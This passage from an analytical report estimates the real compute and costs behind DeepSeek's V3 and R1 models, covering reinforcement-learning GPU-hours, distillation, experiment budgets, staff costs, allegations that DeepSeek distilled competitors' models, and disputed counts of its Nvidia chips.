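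Correcting only the batch error would have made Epoch AI's estimate worse. With the true batch and its original assumption about speed, Epoch AI would have calculated 5,100 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 for R1-Zero, a twentieth of the reported cost. It had also calculated that utilization would have to be about 5 percent for reinforcement learning to cost as much as pretraining, and called that unrealistic. On the same basis, DeepSeek's figures imply a utilization of 1.2 percent. Reinforcement learning still cost far less than pretraining, but only because the model generated so little text.

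The true utilization was probably somewhat higher, since 8 FLOP per parameter is a low count. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model after each batch. After the first update, the model differed from the one that had generated the answers, so training needed a new forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter. The reference copy also had to process every answer, which adds another 2. At 12 FLOP per parameter, utilization is 2.6 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, or about 5 percent if answers averaged 8,000 tokens. The comparable figure for V3's pretraining is 39 percent.

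Chips are much less efficient at this kind of work because a model writes an answer one token at a time, whereas in pretraining it processes all the tokens of a text together. Answers also differ in length, and the cluster can't start the next round until it has finished the longest one. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps made up 650 rounds that averaged 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens per second, a single answer at the first limit takes 11 minutes and one at the second limit takes 22. If at least one answer in every round had reached the limit, generating those answers would have taken 143 of the 198 hours.

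That is an upper estimate, since some rounds may have finished sooner and DeepSeek used V3's extra prediction module to write the longest answers faster. It still shows that 198 hours is a reasonable time for the run and that most of the cluster could have been idle for much of it. According to the supplement, DeepSeek's software also moved whole models out of the chips' memory and loaded others between the phases of each round.

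The published GPU-hours also provide a check on the published batch size. With the 65,536 answers per step that Epoch AI assumed, completing 10,400 steps in 101,000 GPU-hours would have required 2,200 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, more than the H800's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. DeepSeek therefore could not have used a batch that large and reported a smaller one without also understating the hours.

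Guo and colleagues say the 10,400 steps correspond to 1.6 passes through the training questions, which at 32 questions per step would mean about 208,000 different questions. But the supplement lists fewer than 90,000 on reasoning, and with those the run would have made about four passes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the compute estimate, which depends on how many answers the model generated, not how often each question came up.

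R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours are harder to check because DeepSeek hasn't said how many steps the first reinforcement learning stage took. Fine-tuning accounts for little of the total, since two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens would take about 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. R1-Zero used 9.7 GPU-hours per step, and at that rate the 1,700 steps of the second stage would take another 16,500. That leaves roughly 22,000 GPU-hours for the first stage, enough for about 2,300 steps, which is a plausible number.

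### What R1 gained

R1 took about 5 percent more GPU-hours than V3 alone. On some tests the difference in scores is enormous. The figures below come from the supplement, and SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

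The improvement on AIME doesn't seem to come from seeing the problems in training. V3's training text extends to July 2024, after the 2024 exam, so DeepSeek also tested the models on the 2025 exam. V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3, a larger gain than on the 2024 exam.

V3 is a flawed baseline, however, because DeepSeek had used R1 models in V3's post-training, according to a passage that Willison quoted. V3's AIME score of 39.2 therefore includes some benefit from reinforcement learning, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for its post-training exclude the compute spent training those R1 models. The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 during R1-Zero's training is a better measure of what reinforcement learning added to the base model.

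Even that rise came partly from R1-Zero learning to reason better and partly from its learning to write much longer answers, which take more computing every time someone uses the model. DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8 percent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent and wrote an average of 711.

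To test whether generating more text would be enough for GPT-4o to match R1, DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. This used more tokens than R1 but barely improved the score. On AIME 2024, 64 attempts raised GPT-4o from 9.3 to only 13.4 percent, while the same kind of voting raised R1 from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. GPT-4o can't use one separate attempt to correct another, whereas R1 can review its own working and try a different approach.

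The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that R1's training taught it to make use of long answers, and that its scores depend on both the training and the length. R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. But GPT-4o is a different model with different pretraining. A cleaner test would have V3's base model write answers as long as R1's without the reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek reports no such result.

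The gain on SimpleQA is more surprising, because R1-Zero's training questions covered mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rewards supplied no new text about the world. R1-Zero scored 30.3, compared with 20.1 for V3's base model. It probably recalled facts better because it could work toward an answer before giving it. But on a Chinese version of the test, R1 scored 63.7, below V3's 68.0.

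### Repeating the method on smaller models

DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on two of Alibaba's openly released base models. One was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its training text could not have included the output of reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Specialized training text apparently helped, since the general 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had tried earlier made no such progress.

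DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. This brought it to 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0 percent of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had made from a model of the same size. Qwen2.5-32B uses nearly as many parameters per token as V3, so with the same batch size and answers of similar length, this experiment would have required almost as much computation as training R1-Zero. DeepSeek's cost table does not list it separately.

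Other laboratories have also tried the method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that their attempts suggest it can produce strong reasoning without examples from OpenAI's models. These experiments make it more credible that reinforcement learning produced R1's abilities. They are much weaker evidence about R1's cost, because a smaller model trained on other hardware doesn't show how many hours DeepSeek's 512 chips ran.

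### What R1's scores reveal about pretraining

A reasoning model's score depends on its base model, its reinforcement learning and the length of its answers, so the score alone can't show how much computing went into pretraining. V3 and R1 share a pretraining run, but their AIME scores differ by 40 points.

Denain's GPQA Diamond trend shows how large the resulting error can be. If ten times more training compute adds about 12 points, R1's lead of 12.4 points over V3 would correspond to nearly 11 times V3's compute. DeepSeek reports only 5 percent more GPU-hours. Measured in FLOP, all the work from V3's base model to R1 comes to less than 1 percent of V3's pretraining compute, even assuming long answers and 12 FLOP per parameter.

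Distillation makes benchmark scores an even worse guide to training compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on R1's 800,000 samples, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest had only 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9 percent on AIME 2024, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0 and GPT-4o at 9.3. Someone judging by this test alone would conclude that it had used more training compute than either. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 percent after the same fine-tuning, 25.6 points more than the same base model scored after reinforcement learning alone.

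The same thing happened in the third stage of R1's own development, when DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on the samples. The resulting model scored 78.1 percent on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, after roughly 2,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning instead of 101,000 of reinforcement learning. Most of the compute went into finding good reasoning in the first place, so a developer who already has the text can skip most of it.

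Scores still set a loose lower limit on the base model's quality, as the failure of DeepSeek's small general models suggests. But distillation lowers that limit, and a base model can reach it through better training text or more compute.

Reinforcement learning is also easy to miss when regulators or analysts count training compute in FLOP. Because R1-Zero's chips ran at about a twentieth of their pretraining speed, a run with only 5 percent of V3's pretraining FLOP would have taken about as many GPU-hours as the pretraining. DeepSeek had reasons to do more reinforcement learning, since *DeepSeek-R1* says the company had used little of it for software engineering, where checking answers took too long, and planned to address this in later versions.

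## Work and spending outside the reported runs

DeepSeek's cost tables cover the runs that led directly to V3 and R1. They leave out earlier experiments, but DeepSeek described some of these in enough detail for outsiders to estimate their compute. The published experiments took about a fifth as much computation as V3's pretraining. Other developers' records suggest that the full cost of the research was several times that of the final run.

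### The experiments in the V3 report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes tests of three changes: predicting an additional token, a new way of spreading work evenly across the experts, and training in 8-bit arithmetic. For each change, DeepSeek trained one model with it and one without it at each of two sizes, about 230 billion and about 16 billion total parameters.

The six-operation rule gives the compute of each run. A model with 20.9 billion active parameters, trained on 540 billion tokens, takes:

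6 × 20.9 billion × 540 billion ≈ 6.8 × 10²² FLOP

The same calculation for all the runs with published token counts gives:

| Experiment | Runs | Active parameters | Tokens per run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional token, large models | 2 | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 1.35 × 10²³ |
| Expert balancing, large models | 2 | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 1.45 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, large models | 2 | about 21 billion (assumed) | about 900 billion | 2.26 × 10²³ |
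| All three tests, small models | 6 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.15 × 10²³ |
| Failed 8-bit method, small model | 1 | 2.4 billion (assumed) | about 300 billion | 0.04 × 10²³ |
| Total | 13 | | | 6.25 × 10²³ |

The total is 19 percent of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the same rule gives for V3's pretraining. DeepSeek doesn't say how many active parameters the models in its 8-bit tests had, so their counts in the table are assumed to match those of the other models of the same size.

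The true total could be lower if DeepSeek used the same unmodified model, or baseline, in more than one test. If it trained one large baseline on 900 billion tokens, saved copies after 540 and 578 billion, and used only one small baseline, the total would fall to about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14 percent of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek probably didn't reuse baselines that much, because the small baselines in the first two tests scored differently despite training on equal amounts of text. They scored 20.7 and 22.0 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and 25.4 and 27.1 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

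At V3's own training speed, the higher total would take about 506,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. The cluster of 2,048 chips could have done the work in about ten days. The actual number of hours was probably higher, because the 8-bit tests needed comparison models trained in slower 16-bit arithmetic.

The experiments were cheap because DeepSeek used smaller models and trained them on 2 to 9 percent as much text as V3. But a company can run many experiments at that cost, and DeepSeek published only a few. It also mentions testing expert balancing on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but doesn't say how many tokens it trained them on.

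In the failed run, DeepSeek tried a simpler way of scaling the 8-bit numbers in the backward pass, with one scaling factor for each block of 128 by 128 numbers. Training diverged, meaning that the model's errors grew instead of shrinking. DeepSeek described this failure because it explains a design choice in V3. Less informative failures that it did not publish would also have used chip time, so the published experiments give only a minimum for the chip time DeepSeek spent on experiments.

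### What other developers spend on experiments

Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, measured the GPU-hours it used to develop Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings took another 6.85 million, or 82.2 percent of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs would have cost $3 million and the whole project $16.7 million.

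Experiments used 68.5 percent of the GPU-hours in pretraining, 91 to 93 percent in reinforcement learning and 97.5 percent in mid-training, which trains the model on carefully selected text between pretraining and post-training. The later stages have short final runs, and the developers tried many versions of each. Lambert writes in Interconnects that his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the method for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model.

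Development took a smaller share of Ai2's earlier work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put the impact of development at about half that of training, or about a third of the two combined. Morrison and colleagues restate the earlier figure as about half of total compute. By either figure, the share rose sharply as Ai2 added more training stages.

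*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on its models of that name, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of how developers usually report training costs, then describes what such figures miss. Ai2 needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100s to train its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from start to finish. It spent five days on reinforcement learning and lost at least one of them to instability.

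Commercial companies don't publish records this detailed, so outsiders estimate the share from financial documents. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's 2024 spending. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion and brings the total for research and development to $5 billion.

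Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs behind models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute.

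The investor documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter of the year, so even the $5 billion is uncertain. But the final runs would need to have cost five times the central estimate to make up half of OpenAI's spending.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), provided better spending data when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took each company's compute budget from its listing documents and estimated the cost of its final runs from the size of its models and the text they were trained on. They estimated that final runs made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million compute budget and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million.

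Both percentages are very uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent. Z.ai's budget includes only computing bought from other companies, so any research on its own machines would lower its share. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization in pretraining. If these companies had reached V3's 39 percent, their final runs would have cost less and made up a smaller share.

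These percentages are shares of spending or GPU-hours. Experiments would probably make up a smaller share of total FLOP, because chips sit idle more often when engineers are debugging or waiting between tests.

### Applying the ratios to V3

Lambert estimated in early 2025 that V3's pretraining experiments had used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. He based this on the common practice among laboratories of running thousands of small trials, usually on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, before starting a large run.

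That practice could add up to almost any total of compute. A thousand runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, on 20 billion tokens each, would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of V3's pretraining. A thousand runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens each, would take about 13 times as much compute as V3. Lambert did not say how many runs of each size he meant, so his estimate rests mainly on his experience of training models at Ai2. Later measurements support the estimate, though they also come from Ai2. Pretraining experiments for Olmo 3 took 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as the final pretraining runs.

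The next table shows how much computing V3 would have taken in total if DeepSeek had divided its work as each of these developers did. The first row adds only the 13 published experiments to the final run.

| Basis | Final run's share | V3's total GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published experiments | 85% | 3.3 million | $7 million |
| Lambert's estimate | 20–33% | 8.4–13.9 million | $17–28 million |
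| MiniMax | 22.6% | 12.3 million | $25 million |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 15.7 million | $31 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22.7 million | $45 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 29.0 million | $58 million |

The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could supply about 18 million GPU-hours a year. DeepSeek could therefore have matched the ratios of MiniMax or Ai2 within a year on that cluster alone, but matching OpenAI's would have taken about 19 months.

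The company figures are hard to apply to one model because OpenAI's budget also paid for video research and for projects that never became products, and because a company's ratio can change from year to year. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in development, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

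DeepSeek might have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI because it was following others. A follower can read published research, learn from rumors which methods work, or train on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this effect. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as the argument predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. But DeepSeek changed more of its model's design than a company copying a known method would, so it had to use chip time to test its form of attention, its way of balancing the experts and its 8-bit arithmetic.

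A total computing cost of $17 million to $58 million for V3 seems reasonable, but that range is inferred from other companies. If it is right, the usual headline figure is too low by a factor of three to ten. Even the top of the range is about 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

### Owning the chips and paying the staff

The estimates above use DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 for every GPU-hour. But DeepSeek used its own chips, and an owner's costs differ from a renter's. Lambert wrote that he didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, while Patel and colleagues reported that it mostly runs its own data centers.

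At Lambert's market price of $30,000 for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, or 11 times the reported cost of V3, before servers, networks or buildings. But the chips can be used again after the run ends. If an owner keeps them busy for four years, they cost about $0.86 per GPU-hour, and V3's share would be $2.4 million. If they are idle half the time, the cost per hour of use doubles to $1.71.

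Electricity adds little to the cost. Morrison and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3's final runs used about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, V3 would have needed 3.7 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $370,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under the same assumptions, electricity for a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $11.5 million a year, in line with Lambert's estimate of more than $10 million.

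The assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour therefore doesn't look too low for an owner who uses the chips well. But a company can train a model like V3 on rented chips for a few million dollars, while buying the machines takes at least ten times as much up front. The owner can then use them for years of experiments.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are much higher because they cover the whole company. Lambert estimated that a year of operations cost close to $500 million. He assumed that DeepSeek had computing power equal to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, that its chips had cost over $1 billion, and that computing alone cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He acknowledged that he knew little about business costs in China.

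Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs. They also say that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, and that the two firms use them for trading, serving customers and research. Both estimates cover a company's machines and budget rather than the cost of V3, whereas the $5.576 million figure covers a single training run.

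Nobody can divide such costs exactly among a company's models. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's form of attention took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek introduced it in V2 and reused it in V3 and R1, so an accountant could assign its cost to one model, spread it over all three, or treat it as general research.

Staff costs are equally hard to assign, but they were certainly large compared with the cost of the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists about 150 people in research and engineering, about 30 in data annotation and 18 in business and compliance. Lambert thought that salaries could easily exceed $10 million a year, which is nearly twice the reported cost of V3's training and would average $72,000 for each of the 139 technical authors he counted. Patel and colleagues repeated an allegation that DeepSeek had offered promising recruits more than $1.3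 million. Probably few of the 150 researchers and engineers earned that much, but if all of them did, the payroll would be $195 million.

DeepSeek also had to collect and clean its text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford's CRFM research center, quotes a company disclosure that mentions legally signed agreements with outside data providers. DeepSeek hasn't named the providers or said what it paid them, so outsiders have no basis for estimating this cost.

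### Text written by DeepSeek's own models

Some of the computing behind V3 went into running other DeepSeek models, which wrote many of the 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. An internal R1 model generated the reasoning examples, while DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier chat model, wrote answers on subjects such as creative writing. Human annotators then checked those answers.

The internal R1 was accurate, but its answers were too long and poorly formatted. DeepSeek therefore put them through several steps before using them:

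1. It trained an expert model for each subject area, such as code or mathematics, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
2. During fine-tuning, the expert saw each problem once with its original answer and once with R1's answer. R1's version came with an instruction to reflect and check the work.
3. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the expert used R1's habits of reasoning even without that instruction.
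4. The expert then wrote answers to many problems, and DeepSeek kept the best ones to train V3.

The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training don't include training the internal R1, but they could easily cover V3's fine-tuning. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, two passes through them would take about 540 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed, leaving about 4,500 for V3's reinforcement learning.

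DeepSeek hasn't published the compute used for the internal R1. The released R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours beyond its base model. If the internal R1 took about as much, including it would raise V3's total by 5 percent. The expert models would each add a few thousand GPU-hours if they trained at R1-Zero's speed. Post-training probably took some 30 times as much compute as the table shows, but still little compared with pretraining, unless DeepSeek had to pretrain a separate base model for the internal R1.

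DeepSeek tested the effect of the expert models' text by training two versions of V2.5, one on that text and the other on ordinary short solutions. The expert text raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 31.1 to 37.4. The average answer on MATH-500 also grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so part of the gain may come from longer answers.

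V3 scored 90.2 on MATH-500, compared with 74.7 for the released V2.5. If the expert text helped V3 as much as it helped V2.5, it accounts for a little over half of that improvement. DeepSeek's engineers also credit distillation for V3's lead over other chat models in mathematics. When V3's chat version is compared with GPT-4o, its scores therefore reflect computing that the cost table leaves out. Comparing V3's base model with Llama and Qwen avoids this problem.

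Generating training text can take a lot of computing. Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU-hours on a US government supercomputer, with a different type of chip, to generate text for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work caused 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, slightly more than all the final training runs. DeepSeek reported using far less, 5,000 GPU-hours, to create R1's fine-tuning samples, but it needed only about 800,000 of them.

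### The dispute over OpenAI's models

A company can also train on text from a competitor's model, which saves much more because the competitor has already paid to train that model. When R1 came out, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained it on their models' answers. Patel and colleagues likewise wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI, but gave no evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid competitors from using its models this way.

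According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told referees during the peer review of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's base model was trained on web data and so had taken in any AI-written text already there.

In the paper's supplement, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek wrote that it had pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added synthetic text. It added that it had noticed some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

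DeepSeek admits that V3 learned from some OpenAI text but denies collecting it on purpose. The admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Outsiders can't check the denial without the training data, which DeepSeek hasn't released. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit on disclosure of how it acquired its data, partly because its account of how it turned V3 into R1 was incomplete.

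Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Tunstall, the referee who thought DeepSeek's method could work without OpenAI's examples, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from them. Other laboratories' results make the denial plausible, but they don't show what DeepSeek did.

V3 is harder to compare with older models even if it learned from ChatGPT's answers only through text on the web. By 2024, the web contained a lot of this text, and Lambert noted that developers find it hard to filter out and may not want to if it improves their models. A base model can gain from these answers without its developer sending a question to OpenAI. But Meta and Alibaba also trained on web text, so this source alone can't easily explain why V3 did better than Llama or Qwen.

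The allegation that DeepSeek secretly trained V3 on OpenAI's answers would not change the number of GPU-hours V3 took, because the chips would have done the same arithmetic on different text. If DeepSeek did so, those answers could be another explanation for V3's high scores, and a company without access to a stronger model might need more compute to match them.

There is no agreed way to add the competitor's compute to V3's total. Generating an answer takes little computation compared with training the model that wrote it. That model also serves millions of customers, and adding all of its training compute to the total for every model that learned from it would count the same computation many times.

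### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI made more specific claims in a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of using distillation in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had detected new methods designed to evade its defenses.

The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried a Reuters report, quoted more of the memo, in which OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party services that hid where requests came from. In another passage, quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation.

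In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model, and to grade answers against set criteria to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed the requests to DeepSeek based on IP addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, and said it had traced accounts to specific researchers at the company.

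These accusations describe specific conduct, unlike the suspicions of January 2025, but they come from two competitors describing their own records. Anthropic has long supported chip export controls and presented its findings as another reason for the controls. Anthropic hasn't published the logs that would let outsiders confirm who sent the requests or whether DeepSeek trained a model on the answers.

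The 150,000 exchanges could also account for very little of V3's pretraining. At 5,000 tokens each, they would contain 750 million tokens, or 0.005 percent of the text. They could matter more in fine-tuning, where DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for R1. But neither accusation shows how DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, or R1, released in January 2025. Anthropic doesn't say when the exchanges took place or connect them with either model, and OpenAI's memo concerned efforts to train R1's successor.

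Some commentators have nevertheless treated the matter as settled. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) presented the claims only as accusations, but a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) said the allegations showed that China relies on distillation to get around chip controls. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1. Mahmood cited a DeepSeek paper on the use of external data. DeepSeek's published account attributes R1's starter examples to its own models and human annotators.

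## Reports on DeepSeek's chips

Published counts of DeepSeek's chips range from just over 2,000, in a paper by its engineers, to more than 60,000, in a press release from the US House committee on China. Both counts could be right, because the engineers were describing one training cluster and the committee was repeating an estimate of all the Nvidia chips DeepSeek had access to.

### From 10,000 A100s to 50,000 Hoppers

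The least disputed chips are the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021, when Nvidia could still legally sell them to China. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, High-Flyer put at least $420 million into DeepSeek and gave it access to Firefly, a supercomputer with 10,000 A100s. An A100 has about a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and no circuits for the 8-bit format DeepSeek used for V3. That makes it a poor choice for training V3 but still useful for smaller experiments.

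Alexandr Wang claimed, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues corrected this about a week later, on 31 January 2025, writing that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of several types, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, an article on the German technology site heise, listed the other 30,000 as H20s and added the 10,000 A100s, for a total of 60,000. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States banned the H800. It has fast links and plenty of memory but far less computing power.

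The speeds in this table are Nvidia's peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal for Nvidia to sell to China? | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 | 312 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 990 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, as of January 2025 | 148 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No | 990 |

If this breakdown is right, five-sixths of the chips were types that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to Chinese customers. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the ban, according to *The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the American think tank IFP. Only the 10,000 H100s, which heise says came from the gray market, would clearly have reached DeepSeek in breach of the export rules.

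The total also makes the fleet sound more powerful than it was. An H20 has 15 percent of an H800's peak speed, so the 50,000 Hopper chips could do about as much arithmetic as 24,500 H800s.

Outsiders can't check how SemiAnalysis reached these numbers. The firm tracks chip shipments and sells the details to subscribers, and the public part of its article gives only what its analysts "believe". They did write that they were confident DeepSeek had invested over $500 million in GPUs. That is well below their $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers, though a server contains much besides GPUs.

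Patel and colleagues also mention DeepSeek job advertisements that promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. The advertisements suggest that DeepSeek's staff had far more than the 2,048 chips used to train V3, although recruiters have reason to exaggerate and the A100s would account for part of the number.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek's clearest statement about its chips is in its 2025 hardware paper, where Zhao and colleagues describe the network that connected V3's training cluster. Each server holds eight GPUs, and each of the eight connects to a separate network, called a plane. One plane can link 2,048 GPUs through two layers of switches, so eight planes can link 16,384. But DeepSeek installed just over two thousand GPUs "due to policy and regulatory constraints", the engineers wrote. They put the cost of a full-size network at $72 million, or about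 $4,400 per GPU.

This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 10,000 H800s. If DeepSeek owned that many, it could have connected them all to the network with capacity left over. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer and keeps them at more than one site, which would partly explain the discrepancy. DeepSeek would also have had good reason not to mention any chips it had acquired in breach of American rules. The paper therefore gives DeepSeek's own figure for the size of one cluster but does not show what other chips the company had.

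On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published an account of the service that runs V3 and R1 for its users. Over 24 hours at the end of February, the service used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, or 1,814 GPUs on average and 2,224 at the peak. A month after its app had topped Apple's download chart, DeepSeek was serving its users with about as many chips as it had used to train V3, and some of them may have been the same chips.

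It is also unclear why DeepSeek would have run its whole service on H800s, as it reported, if it had the 30,000 H20s. Patel and colleagues consider the H20 more efficient than the H100 for answering users, because its memory is larger and faster. Many of the H20s may still have been on order at the time, or High-Flyer may have been using them.

In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed a little more in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which mentions the early tests on A100s but doesn't give the number of chips. CTV News called this the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s. It probably didn't surprise people in the field, since Reuters had already reported that DeepSeek's A100 cluster helped attract China's best researchers, and Zhao and colleagues had cited the Fire-Flyer system as an example of the company's cost-saving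 designs.

### Official allegations and Nvidia's reply

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on China announced the results of its DeepSeek investigation in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*. It wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" been developed with over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which the company "may have" obtained by circumventing export controls. The committee's leaders also wrote to Nvidia to ask for information about customers in 11 Asian countries.

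Claims Journal (2025), which carried a Bloomberg report, traces the committee's number to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek had access to, including those High-Flyer used for trading, but the committee presented this as the number used to develop DeepSeek's AI. The committee's report and the newspaper stories repeat the same estimate, so they are not separate confirmations of 60,000 chips.

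In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official's allegations drew on the government's own information, but the official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded or give details of the shell companies. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number.

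The official added that DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely, in Southeast Asian data centers. Such remote use was generally legal at the time. American rules prohibited sending an H100 to China without a license, but a Chinese company could rent one in a country without such restrictions. The exceptions were companies on an American trade blacklist, which did not include DeepSeek, and cases where the exporter knew the chips would help develop weapons of mass destruction.

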